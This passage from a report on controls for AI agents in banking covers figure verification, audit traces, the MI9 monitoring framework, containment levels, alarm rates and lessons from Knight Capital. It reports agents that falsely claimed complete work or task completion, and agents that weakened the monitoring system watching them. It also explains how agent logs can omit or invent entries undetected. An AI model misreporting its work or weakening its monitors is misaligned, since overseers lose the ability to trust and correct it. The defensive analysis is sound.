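|---|---|---|---|
| Sudjianto and Lau | 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% and 65% of answers correct |
| Hall and colleagues | August 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 597 of 600 subtotals correct |
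| Zhu and colleagues | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 67.5% to 81.8% of failing claims had the right number with the wrong meaning |
| Guan and colleagues | November 2026 | Agents built on five models | 190 of 357 answers wrong |
| Nandula | November 2026 | Ten small open models | 17.1% to 82.7% correct with checkable evidence, in the basic set-up |

The tests differ too much to be used to rank the models, but they suggest that a bank should worry more about whether an agent has found the right company, year, unit and line item than about its arithmetic.

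People also miss errors in financial documents. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers found 44% of planted errors that took reasoning to detect, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicted a table. GPT-4o, now an old model, found 57%, but most of its detections in this category were incorrect. When software escalates a mismatch, it should therefore show the reviewer both figures and the difference, instead of sending the whole memo for another read.

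### Comparing the methods

A bank should always run calculations in code, because this takes little compute and adds very little delay. It prevents arithmetic mistakes, but these made up a tiny share of the errors that Guan and colleagues studied.

A formal solver determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Hall and colleagues and Guan and colleagues both use one called Z3. For Company A's ratio, the conditions might be

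(E = 18.2) ∧ (I = 10.0) ∧ (r = E / I) ∧ (|r − v| ≤ 0.005)

where ∧ means "and", E is EBITDA, I is interest, r is the correct ratio and v is the agent's answer. If v is 1.82, all four conditions can hold. If v is 2.82, they can't, and the solver identifies the ones that conflict.

For a single ratio, a few lines of ordinary code would do the same job as a solver such as Z3, which is more useful when many conditions interact. Guan and colleagues used direct recomputation instead of Z3 to check 600 answers about accounting subtotals, and their system accepted only one of the 96 wrong numerical answers. Most of the protection comes from taking the inputs and the formula from outside the agent.

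Hall and colleagues report that their system accepted no wrong answers across six models and three sets of questions. On subtotals calculated by Qwen3-30B, an open model, a language model used as a judge accepted 87 wrong answers, while their system accepted none.

But the same protection is less efficient with a stronger model. The system rejected GPT-5.5's three wrong subtotals and also 37 correct ones, so more than nine in ten of its rejections were false alarms. Across the tests, the system rejected some correct figures because it had picked the wrong year or misread an item. As models improve, a bank will probably spend more staff time on false alarms for each error it catches.

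The trade-off is worse for complicated answers. On the agents' 357 answers, Guan and colleagues' system accepted 21 wrong ones, compared with the judge's 120, but only 69 of the 167 correct ones. Almost a quarter of the answers it accepted were wrong. The comparison also favours their system, because it could read filing tables that the judge could not, and the researchers designed its checks around errors in the same dataset. On one set of questions where the evidence was only a passage and a table, the answers the judge accepted were slightly more likely to be right than those the system accepted.

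*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a way to check numbers when they are displayed. A database returns each value as a record with an identifier, a subject, a date and a unit. The model has to attach the identifier to any number it writes. The program that displays the text looks up the record and adds a mark only if the two values match. A number with no record appears without a mark. Since the display program controls the mark, the model can't create one by writing "verified".

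The bank chooses how strict the match must be. In Solatorio's demonstration, a model gave the Philippines' 2024 economic growth as 5.69%. The stored value had many more decimal places, so a rule requiring an exact match raised a warning.

Solatorio's rounding rule can accept a wrong number because the software rounds both numbers before comparing them. If it rounds to whole numbers, a displayed ratio of 2.4 matches a true ratio of 1.82, because both become 2. A bank should instead require the displayed number to equal the true value rounded to the permitted number of places, with enough places to show whether the ratio is above or below the covenant limit.

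Solatorio's protocol doesn't yet cover ratios and other derived values. The correct 1.82 and the incorrect 2.82 would both appear unmarked unless the bank's own calculator stored the ratio as a record. The comparison also doesn't cover the words around a number. It would have missed the error when one agent in Guan and colleagues' sample reported that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years and called this the majority.

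| Method | Does it catch 2.82? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution | No, if it uses the agent's inputs | It repeats any error in the inputs or formula |
| Constraint checks | Yes, if one of the rules includes EBITDA | They miss errors that break no rule |
| Formal solver | Yes, if the inputs come from the accounts | It rejects correct answers when the system sets up the wrong problem |
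| Proof-carrying numbers | The number appears without a mark, as the correct ratio would | They show that a number matches a record, not that the sentence is true |

These methods work best together. The bank's calculator can compute the ratio from the register, reconcile EBITDA with the accounts and store the result as a record. The display program can then reject any other value for Company A's coverage. If a number that triggers an action, such as a payment or a loan decision, has no mark, the policy engine should stop the run, because a missing mark is too weak a warning on its own.

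### Which claims have a correct value

All of this assumes there is a correct value to compare with. Not every financial claim has one, so a bank should sort claims by whether they do before choosing a check.

| Kind of claim | Examples | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Last year's interest, an account balance, the total of an invoice | The source, unit, period and arithmetic |
| Dependent on a definition | Adjusted EBITDA, a segment's share of revenue | Whether the calculation follows the approved definition |
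| No correct value at the time of the decision | Next year's earnings, the value of a private company | The inputs, the arithmetic and whether the method is an approved one |

The definition of earnings can determine whether a company meets a covenant. If the loan agreement lets Company A add back one-off restructuring costs, and it spent £2.5 million on closing a warehouse, its adjusted EBITDA is £20.7 million, coverage is 2.07, and it meets the covenant. Coverage of 1.82 is also correct using unadjusted EBITDA, but the covenant test uses the loan agreement's definition. Software that checks the figure against a general list of financial formulas could therefore reject the right answer.

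Someone also has to decide whether the closure was a one-off. If Company A closes a warehouse every year, a credit officer may refuse to add back the cost. Software can apply that decision consistently once the officer has made it.

Such choices are common even in public filings. An agent in Guan and colleagues' sample divided the revenue of one Caterpillar segment by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. The reference answer, 17.5%, used the revenue of all reportable segments instead. Zhu and colleagues list 216 rules that affect their reference answers. An outside authority set 22 of them. Zhu and colleagues chose the other 194 themselves, and another reasonable choice would change some answers. A bank should record who approved each definition and which version the agent used.

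Nobody can know whether a forecast is correct before the bank makes the loan. If the agent predicts EBITDA of £22 million next year, software can confirm that it started from £18.2 million and that the increase is about 21%. Software can also block a forecast that uses last year's interest rates. The bank can store the prediction and compare it with the result a year later, which over many forecasts shows whether the agent is too optimistic.

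Valuations of assets that rarely trade are similar, except that the true value may never become clear. Company A is worth £127.4 million if the bank values it at seven times EBITDA and £163.8 million at nine times. The arithmetic is right in both cases, and the £36.4 million difference depends on which companies the valuer considers comparable. Software can check that those companies come from an approved list and that their prices are recent, and it can escalate a multiple outside the usual range. The screen should label the result as an estimate and show the multiple beside it. If £163.8 million carries the same verification mark as last year's interest bill, the officer reading the memo may mistake the estimate for a fact.

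## Monitoring, containment and the record of a run

A bank can verify every figure in a payment and still send the money to a fraudster. It then needs a good record of the run to find out what its agent did and which control failed, and to stop the agent before it repeats the mistake.

### What the record must contain

Szpruch and colleagues store each run as a trace, a set of linked events. The format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard that engineers use to follow a request through several systems. Each tool call is a "span" within the trace, and the span holds any guard results, approvals and containment actions for that call.

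Take the £48,000 supplier payment from the approval example. Suppose the officer approves it, and the supplier then reports that someone has hacked its email. The trace might look like this:

| Time | Event | Details | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01:50 | Run starts | Agent and model versions, the task, and the employee the agent works for | Orchestration software |
| 10:01:58 | Tool call: read the supplier's record | Old and new account numbers, and the email that supplied the new one | Supplier database |
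| 10:02:05 | Tool call: request a payment | £48,000, the full account number, and the agent's permission | Policy engine |
| 10:02:05 | Guard result | Version of the rule, the recent change of account, and the decision to escalate | Policy engine |
| 10:09:40 | Approval | The officer, the contents of the screen, and the fingerprint of the instruction | Approval system |
| 10:09:41 | Payment | Amount, account number and the same fingerprint | Payments system |
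| 10:34:00 | Containment | Who withdrew the agent's payment permission, and why | Access system |

Each event includes the identifiers of its run and of the event that led to it, so an investigator can work back from the payment to the email. The bank can also use the trace for any incident report it must send its supervisor.

Tallam adds the full chain of people and agents whose authority the action relied on, the policy clauses that applied, and whether each security system carried out the decision. If the bank keeps the clauses and their inputs, it can rerun the policy engine and get the same decision. The language model may give a different answer when rerun, so the bank has to store the model's original output.

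Some records will go missing. If a payment event points to an approval event that nobody can find, the investigator knows that a record is missing and shouldn't conclude that nobody approved the payment. In Tallam's test on 1,000 synthetic workflows, the software had only some of the records and never ruled out an action that had taken place.

Detailed traces contain a lot of personal data. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the decisions and their hashes. A bank can then delete a customer's details and still prove that the rest of the log is intact.

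### The agent's own account

An agent usually ends a run with a message describing what it did. The language model writes this message, and nothing ensures that it matches the tool calls the agent made.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents built on twelve models reviewed sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read no distinctive line from at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. A language model classified the reports, but the researchers used the tool calls to count the files read.

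A credit officer could face the same problem with an agent's memo supposedly based on twelve months of bank statements. The trace would show whether the agent opened all twelve.

Honest reports also leave out a lot. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agent's final report mentioned about one action in eleven. An investigator can't reconstruct a run from such a report, although the omissions aren't a fault in themselves, since a summary should be short.

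The model's explanation of its reasoning is weak evidence for the same reason, but it is still worth keeping. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. If the payments agent's reasoning mentions an email from the supplier, the investigator can check the tool calls to see whether the agent opened it.

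### Records outside the agent's control

The record of tool calls is better evidence because software writes it as the calls happen. But in most agents, the orchestration software that runs the agent also writes the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting that software.

Such records can be unintentionally incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the records did not show that anything was missing.

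Many firms protect their logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so that later edits break the chain. The chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues made one agent's software omit or invent an entry in each of 28 runs, and its hash chain passed verification every time. A separate ledger of the traffic between the software and the model exposed all 28. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, comparison with the ledger found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. The tests used short coding tasks, so a bank would need to repeat them on its own agents.

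A bank's payments system already keeps a record that is independent of the agents' traces. If that system lists 16,000 payments in a day and the traces contain 15,998, the bank needs to explain the two missing payments. It should also look for payments that appear in a trace but never reached the payments system.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why this comparison matters for what a bank tells its supervisor. If a bank claims that "a person approves every payment above £25,000" and its approval records are complete, a single unapproved payment above that amount would disprove the claim. To support the claim, the bank needs a record that would reveal every unapproved payment above that amount, including any that the agent's software left out.

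In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of the internal system that monitors them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Banks should therefore keep records and enforcement outside the agent's control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

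The agent's credentials should not allow it to edit logs, silence alerts or change policies. A coding agent may have good reasons to edit software that contains a monitor, so someone else should approve any change to the monitor. The bank should also store the latest hash of each log somewhere its administrators can't alter, because a person with full access could otherwise rewrite the whole chain. If the monitor stops sending signals, the payments system should stop accepting the agent's payments.

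### How MI9 works

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, August 2025) combines monitoring and containment in one six-part framework. Its authors come from Barclays' model risk team and Columbia University, and they published it as their own views, not the bank's.

The agency-risk index decides how closely to watch an agent. Staff score it from 0 to 3 on four criteria in each of three dimensions: autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much it remembers between sessions). If A, D and C are the total scores for each dimension, then

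index = (A/12 + D/12 + C/12) / 3

If the payments agent scores 6 for autonomy, 3 for adaptability and 6 for continuity, its index is 0.42, which puts it in the second of four tiers. The index leaves out how much money the agent can move, so raising its payment limit from £1,000 to £1 million need not change the score. MI9 includes financial exposure later, as a factor in choosing how to contain an agent. Szpruch and colleagues' tiers are a better guide for payments because they depend mainly on permissions and potential harm.

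The telemetry component collects action events, such as tool calls; coordination events, such as messages to people or other agents; and cognitive events, such as setting a goal or reading from memory. Cognitive events could give early warning, but the bank often has to rely on the agent's software to report them, and some software reports little beyond tool calls.

Authorisation monitoring reassesses an agent's permissions as its goals and behaviour change. In one example from the MI9 paper, a retail banking agent starts trying to configure computer systems, and MI9 withdraws the agent's administrator rights.

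The conformance engine checks the order and timing of events with finite-state machines, programs that are always in one of a fixed set of states. In the paper's example, a request for a bank transfer moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the machine accepts the transfer. Otherwise it may report a violation. This prevents a loss only if the payments system holds the money until the manager approves. A manager who needs four minutes to check an invoice would miss the 60-second deadline.

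If the manager approves after 50 seconds but a network fault delays the record beyond the time the engine allows for late events, the engine will report a violation that never happened. So for this rule, Wang and colleagues can't be right that late events may cause the engine to miss violations but never to stop legitimate work.

The last two components detect drift, meaning changes in behaviour across runs, and contain the agent by degrees.

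### Results on synthetic scenarios

Wang and colleagues compared MI9 with two combinations of existing tools on 1,033 invented scenarios, 366 of them from finance or banking. Both combinations used Open Policy Agent, a policy engine. One added OpenTelemetry and the other LangSmith, a service for tracing AI applications.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
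| Types of violation detected | 94.4% | 84.4% | 60.5% |
| Violations with an earlier warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
| Attempted violations blocked | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

For payments, the last row matters most. MI9 detected almost every violation but blocked fewer than six in ten.

The comparison is also weak evidence for how MI9 would perform in a bank. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs representing each system's output, and scored those logs. The results may therefore reflect how Gemini predicted a framework like MI9 would behave. The scenarios also do not match a bank's main concerns, since 148 involved attempts to extract information from a model, but only three involved social engineering and four involved insiders. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs testing in live systems and against attackers who target MI9 itself.

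A more useful test would replay a bank's own traces, with known frauds added, through working software. The bank could then run MI9 alongside a live agent without letting it block anything, and count the alarms.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a bank's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It misses five harmful calls and raises 95 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

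In general, the share of alarms that are real is

dh / (dh + f(1 − h))

where h is the share of calls that are harmful (0.001), d is the share of harmful calls the detector catches (0.95) and f is the share of harmless calls it flags (0.01). When h is tiny, f matters much more than d:

| Harmful calls caught | Harmless calls flagged | Alarms a day | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1,094 | 9% |
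| 99% | 1% | 1,098 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 195 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 105 | 90% |

Reviewing 1,094 alarms a day at four minutes each would take about 73 staff hours. Staff would see more than ten false alarms for every real one, and would probably start dismissing alarms too quickly.

Tests can hide this problem by including too many attacks. About 65% of the MI9 scenarios contained one. With that mix, more than 99% of the alarms from the detector in this example would be real. Wang and colleagues report a very low "false positive rate", but they calculate it as false alarms divided by all alarms, so it would rise sharply in a bank where attacks are rare. A bank needs to know what share of harmless calls the detector flags.

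Language models that look for suspicious records can raise many more false alarms. When Dai and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether records had been altered, it flagged 85% of the altered ones but also 42% of the clean ones. If 100 of 100,000 records were altered, it would catch 85 of them and wrongly flag about 42,000 clean ones. The outside ledger flagged none of the 84 clean records, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

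The bank can increase the share of alarms that are real, without a better detector, by checking only calls that have side effects. Suppose 10,000 of the daily calls have side effects and all 100 harmful calls are among them. The detector would then raise 194 alarms, of which 49% would be real. The bank would need a different control for agents that read data they shouldn't.

### Drift when no run breaks a rule

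An agent's behaviour can become riskier even though every run follows the rules. Suppose a bank lets the payments agent verify a supplier in either the official company register or the bank's own records. The agent used the register in 40% of runs when the bank approved it, but uses it in only 10% thirty weeks later. If a fraudster has got a fake company into the bank's records, the agent is now only a quarter as likely to check that company against the register.

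Szpruch and colleagues call this orchestration drift. It might be caused by a vendor's update to the model or by a register that has become slow. It could also be harmless, if the bank now pays more suppliers it knows well. MI9 compares runs that have the same goal, which is meant to allow for such differences.

For patterns of events, MI9 uses a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

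Here p is the share of runs of each type in the baseline, q is the share now, and m is the average of the two. D is 0 if the patterns are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the register example, the share of runs that used the register fell from 40% to 10%, so p is 0.4 and 0.6, q is 0.1 and 0.9, and D is about 0.09. The bank has to decide whether a D of that size is large enough to investigate. D would be the same if use of the register had risen from 10% to 40%, so someone also has to check whether use rose or fell.

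Small samples make gradual change harder to detect. With 1,000 runs a week, the share using the register would normally vary by about three percentage points by chance. If the true share falls by one point a week, comparing each week with the last will probably never raise an alarm. MI9's thresholds adapt to past variation, so they could also miss the decline. The bank should therefore also compare current behaviour with a fixed baseline from the date it approved the agent.

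Szpruch and colleagues also recommend watching for near-misses. If runs escalate when confidence falls below 0.70, and typical confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.72, no run has broken a rule but the safety margin is almost gone. Their transition system can prevent drift into forbidden moves, but not a shift from one permitted path to another, as in the register example, so their claim that it prevents orchestration drift is too broad.

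MI9 treats drift as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation. If a trading agent's position sizes change while its goal stays the same, MI9 monitors the agent more closely and limits its positions until a person has reviewed the change.

### Containment by degree

MI9 has four levels of containment and keeps complete shutdown for emergencies. For the payments agent, they might work like this:

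| Level | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The agent continues, with more logging and human checks on high-risk payments | Harmful payments that look routine still go out |
| No new plans | The agent finishes its current task but can't start another | The current task may be the harmful one |
| Fewer tools | The agent can read invoices but not send payments | Suppliers go unpaid |
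| Isolation | The agent works in a copy of the system with simulated results | The agent may tell a real supplier about a simulated payment |
| Shutdown | The agent stops | Tasks remain half-finished |

A bank's response to an alarm should match the strength of the evidence. If only 9% of alarms are real, shutting down the agent after each one would mostly interrupt legitimate work. Holding only the suspicious payment would disrupt much less. But if the agent tries to pay an account that a fixed rule prohibits, the bank can safely withdraw the agent's payment permission at once. The bank must also withdraw the permissions of any other agents to which that agent has delegated work.

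Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that is monitored more closely when it deviates from its strategy by more than two standard deviations, and isolated when a position exceeds 150% of its limit. If deviations follow a normal distribution, about 5% of ordinary observations would trigger the extra monitoring. The 150% threshold is too generous, because a guard could block any order that would take the position above its limit. Someone else must also manage the oversized position once the agent is isolated. Wang and colleagues warn that an abrupt stop can leave positions unhedged, which is a familiar problem with trading kill switches.

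Containment can harm customers who have done nothing wrong. If the bank suspends the rent agent on the first of the month, thousands of tenants may pay late. The bank needs another way to make these payments and should tell customers promptly that the agent has stopped.

An isolated agent should have no way of contacting customers, because it may tell them a task is finished when it isn't. In tests on nine systems, *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. A bank that removes the payment tool and passes the work to staff creates much the same situation. A customer might then read "your rent has been paid" while the payment is still in a queue. Confirmations should come from the payments system instead.

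### Half-finished and irreversible transactions

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave the bank's systems inconsistent. If the agent marks an invoice as paid but loses access before sending the money, the invoice disappears from the list of unpaid bills while the supplier is still owed. If the agent sends the payment but is stopped before recording it, its replacement may pay again. A unique identifier for each payment prevents the second payment, provided the payments system rejects any identifier it has already processed.

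Tallam proposes handling such cases with the saga pattern, a long-established method in which each step of a transaction has a second step that undoes it. If the task fails, the software runs the undoing steps in reverse order:

| Step | How to undo it |
|---|---|
| Reserve £48,000 in the budget | Release the reservation |
| Mark the invoice as "payment in progress" | Mark it as unpaid |
| Send the payment | Ask the receiving bank to return it |

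Only the first two steps are fully under the bank's control. Tallam proposes that the bank classify each action in advance as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and require explicit authorisation for the irreversible ones. The payment should also come last, so that the bank can still cancel everything if an earlier step fails.

Undoing steps can cause new errors when several agents share the same records. If a second agent has already spent the £48,000 that the first one released, restoring the original reservation would commit the same money twice. The software has to check the current state of the budget before it changes anything.

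No software can guarantee that a bank will recover a payment sent to a fraudster, who may empty the account within minutes. In the example, the officer approved the payment at 10:09 and the bank withdrew the agent's permission at 10:34. Withdrawing permission protected the next supplier, but a one-hour hold on payments to new account numbers would also have saved the £48,000.

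## Which controls can run at machine speed

Stock markets had to deal with fast software long before AI agents existed. A trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone reads the first alert, so regulators require brokers to check orders automatically before they go out. The broker Knight Capital lost a large sum in 2012 because its software did not check orders just before sending them to the market.

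### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in installing software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. It is a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

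Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS ran on eight servers. In the days before 1 August, a technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg afterward. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

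On 1 August, 212 customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server. Power Peg kept sending smaller orders for each of them because it no longer had a count of the shares already traded. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight had warnings and controls, but none of them stopped the orders:

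- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders.
- The main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades and didn't display the limits. It raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.
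- Engineers tried to fix the fault while SMARS was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace the account would have reached its $2 million limit in about a second, so an automatic block would have prevented almost all of the loss. The senior staff who saw the positions growing couldn't quickly work out where they came from.

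In a review the year before, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. A bank could likewise test every control on its AI agents and still miss an unguarded route to the payments system.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

Knight broke SEC Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), which had applied since 2011. The rule requires a broker to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. The financial limits must stay under the broker's exclusive control, so a customer can't loosen them.

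The EU has similar rules under MiFID II, its main law on investment markets, and a version of them became part of UK law after Brexit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) is more specific than the US rule:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range |
| Maximum value and volume | Block unusually large orders |
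| Message limit | Caps the number of new orders, changes and cancellations |
| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee restarts it |
| Market and credit limits | Block orders that would take the firm over its own risk limits |
| Real-time alerts | Warn staff within five seconds of an event |
| Kill function | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders immediately |

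The checks that block orders are fast because an order has a few fixed fields and the limits are numbers. The software only has to do a little arithmetic and compare numbers, without interpreting anything. Suppose a program submits an order to buy 5,000 shares at £4.20 when the last price was £4.10. A 5% collar allows prices up to £4.305, so the price passes. The order is worth £21,000, which is below a £50,000 maximum. If the firm already has £1.96 million of exposure and a £2 million limit, the order would raise its exposure to £1.981 million, which is also within the limit.

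The European Commission requires firms to count every order toward the running total as soon as they send it, whereas Knight's position limits left out orders that had not yet executed. Servers that send orders for the same firm also have to share one total. Otherwise, with £40,000 of the limit unused, two servers could each approve a £30,000 order and together exceed it.

A fast check can also have the wrong limits or miss some orders. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that relied on separate controls without looking at the total. Other firms set limits without considering how much trading a stock could absorb, or exempted certain types of order. Knight's price limit didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders.

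Under the European rules, software handles the normal flow of orders, and people decide only a small number of exceptions, without delaying other orders. A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

### What carries over to AI agents

Some AI agents already fall under these rules. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published a briefing on supervising algorithmic trading that touches on AI. Trading counts as algorithmic if an algorithm sets any individual parameter of the order, even when people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. If an agent chose the quantity, the order would probably fall under the rules even if a trader submitted it.

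St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that professional traders still do not expect agents to replace them soon. The Bank of England's Sarah Breeden said in a speech that trading firms use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). Private investors have moved faster. The US trading platform Robinhood says that more than 150,000 customers have opened accounts for trading by agents since May (Mondaq, *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans*).

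These controls suit payments well because a payment also has fixed fields. A bank can cap the amount of each payment and the total per hour, reject apparent duplicates, and stop an agent after a set number of payments until an employee restarts it.

The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. A bank could compare the payments its agent has sent with the invoices it has approved. If the approved invoices come to £300,000, the software should refuse any payment that would take total payments above that. This check is especially useful because it works even when nobody predicted the cause of the error.

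Kill functions carry over too, but they cancel only orders that have not executed. A bank's switch could likewise cancel only payments still waiting in a queue. The European rules also require firms to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. A bank needs the same information about its agents to stop one without stopping them all.

Letters and advice are much harder to check at machine speed. If an agent writes to a borrower, "We won't act on the missed covenant this quarter," the message contains no price or quantity to compare with a limit. Yet it could cost the bank more than a large payment would, depending on how a court interprets it.

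Comparing the text with an approved source doesn't fully solve this. Tang and colleagues describe a customer who asked an AI system how to reset their identity verification. The system correctly quoted a procedure under which resets were unavailable in restricted jurisdictions. The customer then discussed a problem with account recovery, asked again, and got practically the same answer. The second answer was still accurate, so a check on the text alone would have passed both, but Tang and colleagues argue that the new situation required a fresh decision about whether to send it.

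Even a share order can be wrong for reasons that don't appear in its fields. In an example from Mondaq, an executive has a £1 million portfolio that includes £250,000 of shares in their own company, and tells an agent to keep those shares below 25% of the total. The executive then moves £200,000 of cash out, which raises the shares to about 31% of the portfolio, so the agent sells some. If the executive moved the cash because they knew that bad results were coming, the sale may be insider dealing, but it would still pass every limit on price, size and credit.

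A chain of individually harmless steps is easier to check quickly if someone has anticipated it. To stop an agent from changing a payee's details and then paying that payee, the software only needs to store a flag when the details change. The conformance engine that Wang and colleagues propose works similarly, and its processing time per event depends on how many patterns it is tracking, not on how long the agent has been running.

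A bank can also make more actions checkable by restricting their form. For example, it might let an agent send arrears letters only from approved templates, with the amount and date filled in from the bank's own records. The letter then has fixed fields to check, like an order. This gives up much of a language model's flexibility, but a routine arrears letter doesn't need much.

### Checks that block and checks that raise an alarm

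A blocking check holds an action until the check has a result. A parallel check runs while the action goes ahead, so it can only raise an alarm or stop later actions. The European Commission treats these as tools for different risks, with firms applying some controls before they submit an order and using alerts and post-trade controls to watch for problems afterwards.

A fast alert doesn't replace a control that blocks the action. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second on average, so an alert that met the five-second standard could have arrived after about 7,400 trades. Wang and colleagues' MI9 framework also detected far more violations than it blocked in simulated tests.

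The most an agent can send out before an alarm takes effect is roughly

exposure = r × t × m

where r is the number of actions per second, t is the time from the first bad action until something stops the agent, and m is the largest action it can take without approval. Suppose a payments agent sends 2,000 payments an hour, each up to £25,000. An alert takes five seconds, and an employee takes four minutes to respond. The agent could send about 136 payments in that time, worth up to £3.4 million. If the alert suspended the agent automatically, it could send about three payments, worth up to £75,000.

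These are worst cases, since most payments are smaller and most would be legitimate. A bank can make a parallel check acceptable by reducing the exposure instead of speeding up the check. Halving either the payment rate or the maximum payment halves the exposure, and capping the hourly total limits it directly.

A bank can also start a slow check early and make the agent wait for the result only before a side effect, such as a payment. In the rent example, a fraud model could examine the customer's message while the agent looks up the payee, last month's payment and the balance. If the model finishes before the agent is ready to pay, the check adds no delay. However, the result covers only the information the model had when it started. If the agent later reads an email with new bank details, the software has to run the check again.

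### How long the checks take

Measured timings for these controls come from small tests, and some parts have only estimates.

Tallam measured average decision times of 5 to 15 microseconds (millionths of a second) over 20,000 decisions, using a policy with 32 clauses. At least 99% of decisions took under 20 microseconds. The longest chain of delegation was the slowest, but a chain of four took less than half as long as a chain of one, so something other than chain length must have affected the timings. Tallam doesn't say what hardware the test used.

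Joshi and colleagues tested an engine that ran as a separate program. A complete decision took under 10 milliseconds, including less than one for the query. Most of the rest was communication between the programs, even though both ran on the same machine (RHEL 9, with the RDFox 7.5 database). The query is fast partly because the engine works out the policy's consequences when it loads the rules, so each decision needs little more than a lookup. Joshi and colleagues call these measurements preliminary and don't state how many requests the engine was handling.

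Since communication takes most of the time, Tallam recommends running the engine next to the agent, either in the same program or in a neighbouring one. The neighbouring program is safer for payments, because an agent that can run its own code might interfere with a check inside the same program.

Tallam estimates that other parts of authorisation take longer. Issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds. Confirming that the agent's machine is in an approved state takes under a millisecond if the system has a stored result, but tens to hundreds of milliseconds if it has to check again. Classifying each record an agent wants to read can also be slow, so Tallam suggests working out in advance which records the agent may read.

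Most of the delay in recomputation comes from fetching the figures. A model-based check needs another language model call, so it will often take about as long as one of the agent's own steps, unless the bank uses a smaller, faster model. People are slower still. Volunteers in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 to 39 seconds per decision, even with no queue.

Load can matter more than the basic speed. Suppose a policy engine handles one request at a time and needs 10 milliseconds for each on average, so that it can handle 100 a second. If requests arrive at random and their processing times vary randomly, the average time for a decision, including the wait, is

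T = 1 / (100 − λ) seconds

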